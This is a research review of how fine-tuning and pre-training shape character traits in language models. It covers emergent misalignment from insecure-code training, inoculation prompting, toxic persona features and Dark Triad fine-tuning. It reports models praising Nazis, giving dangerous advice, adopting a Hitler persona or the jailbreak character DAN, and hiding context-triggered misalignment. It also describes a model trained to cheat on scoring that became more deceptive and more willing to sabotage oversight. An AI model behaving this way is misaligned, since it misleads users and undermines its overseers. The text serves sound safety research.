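The researchers used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that learns by filling in missing words. For each of 435 adjectives, they gave it a sentence with two blanks, in which a person's friends use that adjective to describe their personality. DeBERTa represents each blank as a list of 1,024 numbers, and the researchers averaged the two lists. Adjectives with similar averaged lists correlate positively. The researchers compared the results with 899 sets of people's ratings of themselves or someone they knew.

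The first three factors resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Their similarity to the human factors was 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 on an index where 1 is a perfect match. By the guideline Cutler and Condon adopt, only the first is high enough to count as fairly similar. Neuroticism and openness barely appeared. The correlations had the same sign as the human ones for 75% of all pairs of adjectives, and more often where the human correlation was statistically significant. Cutler and Condon report about 96% agreement for the significant pairs, but their own numbers imply at most about 91%, because the significant pairs with the wrong sign were 4.5% of all pairs, and fewer than half of all pairs were significant.

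DeBERTa's correlations were also much stronger, with an average size of 0.248 compared with 0.086 in the human ratings. Cutler and Condon think human ratings contain the same structure with more noise, rather than a systematic distortion, because the lexical hypothesis says ratings should reflect what the words mean. Their result is hard to apply to the population argument because they compared words, not characters. "Amiable" and "sincere" may have similar lists because they appear in similar sentences, even if a model's amiable characters are no more sincere than its others.

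In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) gave several models 208 first-person stories and measured the probability the models assigned to each of 100 adjectives as a description of the story's author. Five components accounted for 74.3% of the variation, and the researchers matched each to one of the Big Five personality traits.

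However, GPT-4 wrote those stories from instructions that set each of the Big Five high or low, so the five dimensions were already in the material. The original set had ten stories for each of the 32 combinations, which made the traits independent by design, so the results can't show which traits a model would combine without such instructions. The components also match the Big Five only loosely. The ten adjectives at one end of the openness component include "anxious", "withdrawn" and "cold", and none of the ten is an openness word. The study is better evidence that models can infer a character's traits from a story, which step 1 of the population argument needs, than that those traits covary as they do in people.

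### Whose descriptions a model learns from

Even if every description were accurate, text would be an unusual sample of people. A survey usually counts each respondent once, but Cutler and Condon point out that people influence a language model in proportion to how much they contribute to its training text. They also note that researchers can't specify who those people are. DeBERTa's training text included Wikipedia, about 11,000 books and a large collection from Reddit. A famous villain may appear in more documents than most real people.

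Changing only how often each individual appears can completely change a correlation. In this example, four characters each score 1 or −1 on honesty and on kindness. The last three columns show how often each character appears in three collections of text.

| Character | Honesty | Kindness | Balanced collection | Heroes and villains | Rogues and blunt friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and kind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
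| Honest and unkind | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Dishonest and kind | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Dishonest and unkind | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Correlation** | | | **0** | **0.6** | **−0.6** |

All three collections contain the same four characters in different proportions. If training selects only the honest ones, their average kindness will be 0 in the balanced collection, 0.6 in the one dominated by heroes and villains, and −0.6 in the one full of lovable rogues and blunt friends. Human data would predict this correctly only if the sample of people happened to have the same mix as the text.

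Some evidence suggests that the source of the text matters. Cutler and Condon repeated their analysis with 17 other models. One trained on 850 million tweets came reasonably close to the first three human factors, but one trained on health records did poorly. A model built to classify toxic comments produced only one clear factor. These models differed in more than their text, and learning to separate toxic comments from harmless ones could itself reduce personality to a single dimension.

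Fictional machines are a further problem, as Claude Opus 4's plan to make paperclips suggested. A developer's prompts and training examples usually present the Assistant as an AI, so the relevant correlations may be those among the robots and computers in stories. The quiz used by Geng and colleagues averages over characters of every kind. Researchers could have a model produce many characters of one kind at a time, such as people in news reports, villains in novels or AI systems, and measure the correlations separately in each group. If honesty and kindness went together among the people but not among the AI systems, data on humans would predict the Assistant's traits poorly, even if they described the model's human characters well.

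## Fine-tuning on insecure code: choosing a different character or changing one

Prompts and steering don't change a model's parameters, so they provide little evidence about the population argument's third premise, that training selects among characters a model already has. Fine-tuning does change them, and its most closely studied side effect is emergent misalignment.

### Six thousand insecure programs

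Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. After this training, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for. A second model grades each answer for alignment and coherence.

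Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment on four models, with secure code as a control. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Alignment before | After secure code | After insecure code | Coherence after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 42.5 |

GPT-4o's result is the easiest to interpret, because its answers became much worse but stayed coherent. Qwen3 lost about half its coherence even after training on secure code, so part of its fall in alignment may come from general damage to the model. Grading adds more uncertainty, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that measured misalignment shifts substantially when the same answers are scored with different judges or thresholds.

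Betley and colleagues added a second control, in which the answers contained the same insecure code but the users asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned, which is the result the Bayesian calculation implies.

Later work has weakened this result. Nadaf's models became misaligned at least as often with the teaching material as without it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the original version and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

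### Inoculation prompting

If a request can explain away bad behaviour, developers could add such requests to their training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They began each training example with a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then tested the model without that instruction.

In one simple case, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. It then answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added an instruction to speak Spanish to the Spanish examples, the trained model reliably answered in French. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues report that Wichers and colleagues, working at the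 same time with small open models, also found that inoculation lets a model learn a skill without becoming less aligned.

The selection account predicts these results, but so does a simpler one that doesn't involve characters. When a model trains on a response to which it gives probability p, the push on the log odds of that response is proportional to 1 − p. If an instruction raises the probability of flawed code from 0.02 to 0.9, 1 − p falls from 0.98 to 0.1, and the push shrinks in proportion. Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which less surprising examples put less pressure on the model to change in general.

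A placebo instruction closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention errors in the code. It had no protective effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters. Both explanations predict this too, because the placebo neither excuses flawed code nor makes it more likely.

Another of their experiments involves characters more directly. They first taught a small model that Alice answers in capital letters and Bob answers in Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Starting each training example with "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, but "You are Alice" was much less effective at suppressing capitals. A name can therefore stand for a learned habit, but not reliably.

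The most detailed figures come from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for those 90 answers shared an unusual format. When new questions used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. This looks very much like selection, since each answer was harmless on its own and only the person they described connected them to anything worse.

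The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Seven of ten inoculated models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time, and the misalignment rate fell to 6%. But restoring the instruction at test time raised the use of Hitler's name to nearly 100%. Some models also used the name when told never to adopt unexpected characters. That last instruction should have made Hitler less likely if instructions worked only as evidence about who is speaking. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Instructions revive the suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during training, and this similarity predicts how strongly the behaviour returns better than comparisons of the text alone.

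One of the three datasets in *Inoculation Prompting* contains only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on it caused broad misalignment. This is a particular problem for forecasts from human data, because a psychologist with survey data would have had little reason to expect odd taste in music to go with malice. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malign intent in the dataset's answers. Perhaps the answers read like trolling or sarcasm.

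### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations over pre-training text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and found ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

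The strongest of these, the toxic persona feature, activates on the speech of morally questionable characters in pre-training text, and on attempts in chat logs to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

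More direct evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or DAN, a character that users invented to get around safety training. The reward was a single number, so these characters can't have come from the wording of the training answers.

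Other researchers have found similar structure in open models. Vetter and colleagues raised misalignment to as much as 62% by steering with individual features, and found that harmful fine-tuning also weakened features linked to the assistant's identity. Nadaf identified a small set of directions that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

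These results make it hard to argue that fine-tuning builds a villain from nothing, but they don't settle whether it selects an existing one. A direction that pre-training associated with villains could make a villain more likely to answer or make the Assistant itself more villainous, and steering would have the same visible effects either way. Costa and Vicente add that the toxic persona feature might reflect a failure to keep characters coherent.

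Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model showed a mixture of bad behaviour that no single feature reproduced. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. If fine-tuning selects among existing characters, it must raise the probability of several at once, in proportions that depend on the data.

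### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) measured traits with what they call persona vectors. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the vector for evil is the difference between a model's activations when it is instructed to be evil and when it is instructed to be kind. Chen and colleagues also built vectors for sycophancy and for making things up. They showed that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model along such vectors, and that this shift can account for the model's broader misbehaviour.

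Instructions, examples in a prompt and training data all move the model along the same vectors. Marks and colleagues see this as support for the view that fine-tuning selects a different character rather than changing one, and they suggest that training, like prompting, works by conditioning. But two procedures can shift the same measurement and still produce different behaviour.

For each of four models, Li and colleagues recorded which of 2,000 user prompts drew harmful answers after training on insecure code, and which did when the original model was only told to be evil. After training, harmful answers were concentrated on prompts whose internal representations were close to those of the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.75. It was only −0.08 with the evil instruction, and +0.43 with eight examples of evil answers in the prompt.

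Models varied widely around the average for the evil instruction. The correlation was −0.66 in Olmo-3.1, about the same as after training, and +0.69 in Gemma 3. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning does not usually amount to a permanent instruction to be evil. It is weaker evidence against selection, because under the persona selection model the content of a conversation can affect which character answers. A malicious character that appears mainly in contexts similar to the training data would also produce a strong negative correlation.

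### What repeated samples would show

Selection and character change predict different distributions of harmful answers across conversations. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to 20% of questions. Under selection, a malicious character might appear in a quarter of conversations and give harmful answers 80% of the time, while an ordinary character appears in the rest and never gives one. Under character change, the same Assistant might appear in every conversation and give harmful answers 20% of the time.

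As with steering, the overall rate can't tell these apart, but two questions in the same conversation can. If a share wᵢ of conversations goes to character i, who answers harmfully at rate rᵢ, then

P(second answer harmful | first answer harmful) = Σ wᵢrᵢ² ÷ Σ wᵢrᵢ

This is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second. The two questions should be about different traits, such as honesty and cruelty, so that the model can't score as consistent just by staying on one subject.

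The test needs a control. A language model carries only the text from one answer to the next, so it can be consistent only by responding to its earlier answer. The original model might also be consistent with a harmful answer that was already in the conversation. Researchers could insert one, measure how often the original model continues in the same way, and compare that rate with the fine-tuned model's.

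None of the studies discussed here reports such a test within a conversation. The nearest published figures come from *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, which fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on six kinds of bad data and asked each version 350 questions, ten times each. The version trained on insecure code gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, and the other five versions did so for between 87% and 97%. All six rates were lower when each question was asked only once, so the same question could draw both harmful and harmless answers.

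The researchers also asked the models whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fitted them better. The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time.

This is hard to reconcile with a fixed mixture of characters. To give a harmful answer to 65% of questions within ten attempts, the insecure-code model must answer harmfully at least 10% of the time on average. If a malicious character appeared in at least 10% of conversations, regardless of the question, and described itself honestly, the chance of 150 trials with no misaligned choice would be less than one in a million. A malicious character might lie about itself, but lying is a harder explanation to apply to the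 other three models, which almost always identified as misaligned but didn't always behave that way.

Costa and Vicente asked each character the same question ten times. When the answers varied, they usually differed by one point on the scale after training on secure code. After insecure code, between 49% and 74% of the varying sets of answers differed by two points or more, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question spanned at least four of the five possible points, compared with 2 after secure code and none before training. Differences this large look more like different characters answering than like one character with a shifted average. But the prompts named the character, so if fine-tuning only changed which character the model chose, it should not have affected these answers.

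Changes inside the model also suggest that fine-tuning does more than select a different character. Costa and Vicente measured how many independent directions Qwen3 uses to represent 1,000 different characters. After training on insecure code, the number fell by 10.5% at the last layer, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Moving every character by the same amount would have left the number unchanged. However, the difference between insecure and secure code was close to zero when averaged over all layers, and each condition had only one training run.

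How quickly a model recovers might also help show whether fine-tuning chose a different character or changed one. If the ordinary Assistant is still intact, a few good examples should bring it back, whereas a damaged character should take longer to repair. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment in a misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that similarly fast recoveries in its own experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training responses.

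### Easier to learn, or closer to the training data

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on characters, arguing that broad misalignment is easier for a model to learn than narrow misalignment. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to learn both to give bad advice and to recognize when the subject is medicine, whereas a general tendency to do harm requires only the first. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team produced 40% misalignment with 99% coherence in a model of 14 billion parameters, and that the effect can appear when training adjusts only one of a model's weight matrices in the simplest possible way.

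Two later results fit this account. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad harm, but did not find one. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites work that kept misalignment narrow by penalising departures from the original model's behaviour. A narrow solution therefore exists, but training seems to need something like this penalty to reach it.

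Ease of learning and selection are compatible explanations. A general tendency to do harm may be easy to learn because pre-training text contains so many characters who have it. The two explanations differ more clearly if the tendency is the same whatever the training data. Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different bad advice developed very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

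Li and colleagues found that this agreement depends on the format of the data. In Olmo-3.1, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing the medical-advice direction cut misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Nadaf, by contrast, found that four unrelated subjects have a common core. Both findings could be right if the core has several dimensions and each dataset moves a model through it differently, but each finding comes from only one or two models.

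Li and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that harm spreads to prompts according to their similarity to the training data. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Prompts that lay farther away tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This overstates the correlation for individual prompts, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and chose the best layer for each model. Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved misalignment even though the content stayed the same.

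A persona theory based only on the meaning of examples doesn't predict such a large effect of format. It also doesn't predict their finding that adding a random token to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were, because the token isn't evidence about anyone's character. But distance from the training data didn't reliably predict these changes either, and the researchers needed a separately fitted direction to predict them.

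Distance predicts where a model will misbehave but not how, which is the more important limitation for the population argument. A developer can't use distance to predict whether training on insecure code will make a model cruel, dishonest or power-seeking. The persona account is at least an attempt to answer that question.

### Where narrow training did not spread

According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that among Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, fine-tuning on insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in versions specialized for programming. This could mean that a model has to understand code well to recognize the flaws as a sign of bad character, or just that the programming versions learn more from code.

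Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks by exploiting weaknesses in how they were scored. The model scored zero on their main measure of misalignment, which covers malice and illegal advice, but it deceived people more and was more willing to sabotage oversight. The selection account can explain this pattern if people who cheat in the training text are usually dishonest but seldom murderous. But nobody predicted the pattern in advance, so it is only weak support for the account.

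In other cases the misalignment was hidden. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

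Dubiński and colleagues describe these models as having "conditional personas". In the notation of *R²A*, the probability of each character, q, depends on the context, so the result is consistent with fine-tuning choosing a different character. A developer who wanted to use human correlations would then need to know when the new character appears as well as what it is like. A survey might help with what the character is like, but not with when it appears.

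### Whether human correlations predicted anything

None of these studies used a correlation from a human sample to forecast which of a model's traits would change. Marks and colleagues rely only on the general idea that bad traits cluster. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls human priors "useful predictors of LLM behaviour" but gives no figures. Costa and Vicente used questionnaires written for people, but only to compare models before and after training.

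The dark factor, D, would give a more exact prediction. If training selects characters who are high in D, every dark trait should increase, and in the same proportions whatever bad behaviour the model was trained on. The general increase fits the results reasonably well, since bad behaviour in one area often brings bad behaviour in others. But Wang and colleagues found different profiles for insecure code, obviously wrong advice and subtly wrong advice, which doesn't fit the prediction of constant proportions.

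*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* provides the kind of measurements a proper test would need. It scores eight misaligned behaviours before and after fine-tuning and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same kind. Researchers could ask people about the same eight behaviours, use the correlations between their answers to rank the expected side effects of each dataset, and publish the ranking before training any models. They could include the dataset of unpopular tastes, for which the side effects forecast from human data would probably be close to zero.

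## Fine-tuning on Dark Triad questionnaires beside a human sample

None of the insecure-code studies tested people alongside the models. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave several of the same tests to 318 people and 56 fine-tuned models. They concluded that the models "closely mirrored human antisocial profiles".

The Dark Triad is a group of three traits that vary across the general population. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others strategically, with flexible morals. Narcissism combines grandiosity with a sensitive ego, and psychopathy is a lack of feeling for other people. All three are among the nine traits used to derive the dark factor, D.

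### The traits in people

The participants, aged 19 to 77, completed the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire with nine statements for each trait. A second questionnaire measured three kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what others feel, affective resonance is sympathy, and affective dissonance is pleasure at other people's pain. A lower score on the dissonance scale means more pleasure.

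The participants also judged 20 moral dilemmas and played a game in which they could lie to another player for money. Other tasks had them gamble or attack a simulated computer system. The models were not given these last tasks, which depend on feedback from one trial to the next. In all, 277 people had complete data.

Lulla and colleagues predicted each trait from the other measures with LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors that add little, and tested the predictions on participants left out of the fit. The predictions explained 54% of the variation in psychopathy and 26% in Machiavellianism. For narcissism, the figure was −9%, so guessing the average score for everyone would have worked better. The human sample therefore gives little basis for predicting how a narcissistic model would behave.

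In Lulla and colleagues' network analysis of the three traits and the empathy scales, affective resonance had the strongest total connections (1.21), followed by psychopathy (1.07) and affective dissonance (1.00). This also differs from their summary of the human results, which describes dissonance as the central deficit connecting the traits.

### Fifty-six fine-tuned models

The researchers started with seven base models: four from OpenAI, two of Google's Gemini models and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained eight versions of each. Four were "dark" versions, trained on questionnaires about Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or all three. The other four were "light", trained on the same statements with the opposite answers.

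The training sets were small, with 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. Each example asked the model how it would respond to a statement and gave whichever answer, strongly agree or strongly disagree, scored highest on the trait. The researchers reworded some statements so that half the answers were agreements and half disagreements. They then tested each version of the model five times on the Short Dark Triad, which shares no statements with the training sets.

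Training on Machiavellianism raised the average Machiavellianism score from 2.73 to 4.22 on a scale from 1 to 5. It also raised psychopathy from 2.16 to 3.86 and narcissism from 2.65 to 3.60. All four dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, whatever they were trained on. The table gives the changes from the base models' averages.

| Training questionnaire | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
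|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| All three | +1.26 | +1.11 | +1.41 |

Training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy more than training on psychopathy did. One possible reason is that OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the 64 psychopathy statements, so four of the seven base models had a weaker training set.

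The changes after psychopathy training are about 83% of those after Machiavellianism training in all three columns, and selection for D would produce such a constant proportion. Narcissism training raised narcissism relatively more, so a single factor doesn't fully explain the results.

The averages also hide large differences between results. After psychopathy training, for example, psychopathy scores had a standard deviation of 1.27. The significance tests treat repeated runs of the same model as independent observations, which makes the findings look more certain than seven base models can justify.

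### Comparing the sizes

Lulla and colleagues base their case on similar patterns and signs in people and models. For example, Machiavellianism and psychopathy are more closely related to each other than to narcissism in both. Lulla and colleagues do not calculate how well the human correlations fit the changes in the models, which Feng and colleagues did for HEXACO.

The published averages do allow a rough check of size. In any human sample, whatever units the two scales use,

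slope of Y on X × slope of X on Y = r²

where r is the correlation between the traits. In the models, training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy by 1.70 ÷ 1.49 = 1.14 points for each point of Machiavellianism. Training on psychopathy raised Machiavellianism by 1.23 ÷ 1.42 = 0.87 points for each point of psychopathy. The product is 0.99, so human slopes could match both changes only if the traits correlated at about 0.99 in people. The same calculation gives 0.81 for Machiavellianism and narcissism, and 0.80 for psychopathy and narcissism.

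Two nine-statement scales are unlikely to correlate at 0.99 in people, because people's answers contain random error. Even two scales that measured exactly the same trait would correlate at only 0.80 if each had a reliability of 0.8. Human slopes would then predict at most about 80% of the actual change in at least one of the two traits. The human data give the right direction and order, but the models' trait scores moved together more closely than people's could.

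As in the HEXACO experiment, part of the excess may come from dropping the Assistant persona, which scores low on psychopathy. Comparing each dark version with its light counterpart would remove this effect.

The light versions' overall score fell about half as much as the dark versions' rose. It averaged 1.89, which is 0.62 below the 2.51 average of the three traits' baselines. Lulla and colleagues instead compare it with 2.73, the baseline for Machiavellianism alone.

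### Empathy, dilemmas and lies

The other tests are more likely to distinguish the three traits. Each cell in the next table gives figures for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, in that order. The human figures are regression coefficients, with a dash where LASSO dropped the measure. The model figures are changes from the base models.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Affective dissonance (low = pleasure at pain) | −0.20, −0.16, −0.31 | −2.25, −1.47, −1.75 |
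| Cognitive empathy | –, 0.14, – | +0.01, +0.54, +0.22 |
| Accepting harm for a greater good | 0.13, –, – | +22, +18, +21 points |
| Accepting harm without such a reason | 0.01, 0.06, – | +32, +18, +28 points |
| Selfish lies (out of 3) | –, 0.09, – | +0.40, +0.59, +0.50 |
| Truths that help the other player (out of 3) | 0.02, –, – | −0.18, −0.60, −0.39 |

Eight of the nine human coefficients have the same sign as the change in the models. However, most of these signs are easy to guess without human data, since we would expect a callous character to lie more and accept more harm. Cognitive empathy is the exception, because it isn't obvious that narcissists would claim to understand others better.

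Matching the order of the traits is a harder test. For three of the six measures, the trait with the strongest link in people also produced the largest change in models. Chance alone would produce at least three matches about a third of the time. Two of the three matches involve narcissism, which the human measures did not predict, and the third depends on a difference of 0.6 percentage points between Machiavellian and psychopathic models.

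In people, affective dissonance was most closely tied to psychopathy, but in the models, Machiavellian training changed it most. For lying, LASSO kept only the link with narcissism in the human data, yet Machiavellian and psychopathic models also told more lies. LASSO can drop a measure that correlates with a trait if other measures carry the same information, so the mismatch on lying is only suggestive.

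The dilemmas show a clearer difference. In half of them, harming someone serves a greater good, so the rule against harm conflicts with utilitarian reasoning, which favours the best overall outcome. In the other half, both approaches reject the harm. Conway and Gawronski, whose 2013 design the dilemmas follow, estimate the two influences from how often people refuse:

utilitarian influence = refusals when both reject harm − refusals when they conflict

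rule against harm = refusals when they conflict ÷ (1 − utilitarian influence)

After Machiavellian training, the models were less utilitarian and more willing to break the rule against harm. The base models refused 77.7% of the time when utilitarian reasoning and the rule both rejected the harm, and 50.4% when the two conflicted. These rates give a score of 0.27 for utilitarian influence and 0.69 for the influence of the rule. After training, the refusal rates fell to 46.0% and 28.8%, and the scores fell to 0.17 and 0.35.

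Lulla and colleagues call this "moral flexibility", the term they also use for people high in Machiavellianism. But in people, Machiavellianism was linked to accepting harm for a greater good and hardly linked to accepting harm without one. The models accepted both, and their acceptance of unjustified harm rose more, which looks more like general callousness than strategic reasoning.

### What the training statements contain

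The training sets contain no instructions to deceive, endorse harm or reject empathy, so the researchers argue that the models generalized. But the statements in those sets express many of the same attitudes. The psychopathy set trains the model to disagree strongly that seeing an injured animal is torture and that it feels sorry for homeless people. The Machiavellianism set trains it to deny that lying is inexcusable and to agree that it would cheat if it was unlikely to be caught.

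The questionnaires overlap with one another too. The narcissism set includes an item about finding it easy to manipulate people, and the psychopathy set includes one about telling people what they want to hear to get what you want. Both are close to the definition of Machiavellianism, which may help explain why every dark version scored highest on it. The rise in cognitive empathy after narcissism training may also come from the training data, since one example trains the model to strongly disagree that people are sometimes hard to understand.

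A model could therefore do well on the new questionnaire by learning to agree with statements that sound manipulative or cold. This would still be generalization, but between questions with similar meanings rather than between different parts of a character. Training on extreme answers makes this easier. The training examples contain the most Machiavellian answer to all 36 statements. People who score high on Machiavellianism rarely answer this way, so correlations among ordinary people may not hold for such an extreme character.

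The supplement also includes a system prompt telling the model that it simulates personality profiles and will "emulate behavioral patterns associated with specific traits". Lulla and colleagues do not state whether they used it in training, testing or both. In testing, it would instruct the model to play a part, as a persona prompt does. In training, it might work like inoculation prompting.

### How far a match would support selection

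The human study measured each person once, so model results that matched it would match differences between people. The study didn't test whether participants who became more Machiavellian also became less sympathetic. Someone who becomes more calculating in a new job may feel as much for their friends as before. If changing one trait in a model worked like that, its psychopathy should have stayed about the same after Machiavellian training.

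The spread across all three traits therefore supports the population argument more than it supports the view that a model changes as one person does. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the within-person correlation was zero or negative, as it is between typing speed and accuracy. Nobody has measured this correlation for these tests, and it may well be positive.

Even a close match would not prove that training had selected a different character. Training could instead have made the Assistant itself more callous, which would affect its sympathy, its honesty and its answers about manipulation. A model that had learned the general meaning of the statements could also produce the same averages without selecting a character.

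The five repeated runs might help separate these possibilities. After psychopathy training, affective dissonance scores averaged 2.89, with a standard deviation of 1.68. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 2.00, so many scores must have been near one end of the scale or the other. If individual models moved between the ends from run to run, training may have selected different characters in different runs. If some models were always callous and others never were, the spread would only show that training worked better on some models. The published averages pool the runs and the models, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

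### Training one trait while holding others fixed

In a more controlled experiment, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, trained adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights, to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits. The training description specified a high or low level of one trait and no variation in the other four. In Llama-3.1-8B, all ten adapters changed their target trait most, but they also changed the others.

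The result is much more specific than the Dark Triad one, which is what we would expect from selection if the examples identify characters who are extreme on one trait and average on the rest. In that case, how far other traits move depends on both the examples and how traits correlate across the model's characters. A developer could at least partly override a correlation between honesty and kindness by specifying both.

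Baines and colleagues suggest that the remaining side effects may come from correlations in the pre-training data, or from associations in the teacher model that wrote the examples. A simpler explanation for some of the apparent links between traits may be the training method itself. A control adapter, trained not to vary on any trait, made the model apologize for mistakes it hadn't made almost as often as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Researchers would need to subtract the control's effect before comparing the rest with human slopes.

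Side effects can be hard to forecast from human data. For example, lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests. Human data could have supported a forecast of either more or less compliance, because the description of agreeableness included both compliance and concern for others.

Training for warmth can make a model worse in ways that a correlation between people would not suggest. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, "Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy". If kind people also tend to be honest, a forecast from human data would miss a warm model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

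*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a change that fits the human pattern better. A model called Combined Unsafe scored low on all three Dark Triad traits until an invented word it had learned appeared in its system prompt. All three scores then rose almost to the top of the scale. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fell while neuroticism rose, as the human stability factor implies. Steering had rarely linked conscientiousness with neuroticism. Extraversion also rose, but openness hardly changed, so the link between them seen in humans did not appear. The word switches these changes on together, which looks like selection but doesn't isolate the effect of one trait on another.

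### Continued pre-training on different texts

Questionnaire answers and character descriptions directly specify the personality a model should have. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) instead continued the pre-training of Llama-3-8B on ordinary text. They made 11 versions, each trained on about 69 million tokens from a different mixture of sources, such as court documents, classic literature or technical forums. If a model's personality reflects the people who wrote its training text, each version should become more like the writers in its mixture.

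The versions then answered about 1,000 Big Five statements. Extraversion fell in all 11 versions, from 3.33 to between 2.91 and 3.16, which suggests that the drop came from further training in general. The largest change in any other trait was a fall in neuroticism from 3.14 to 2.75, in the version trained on classic literature. The version trained on medical papers and Wikipedia had the highest conscientiousness, at 3.46.

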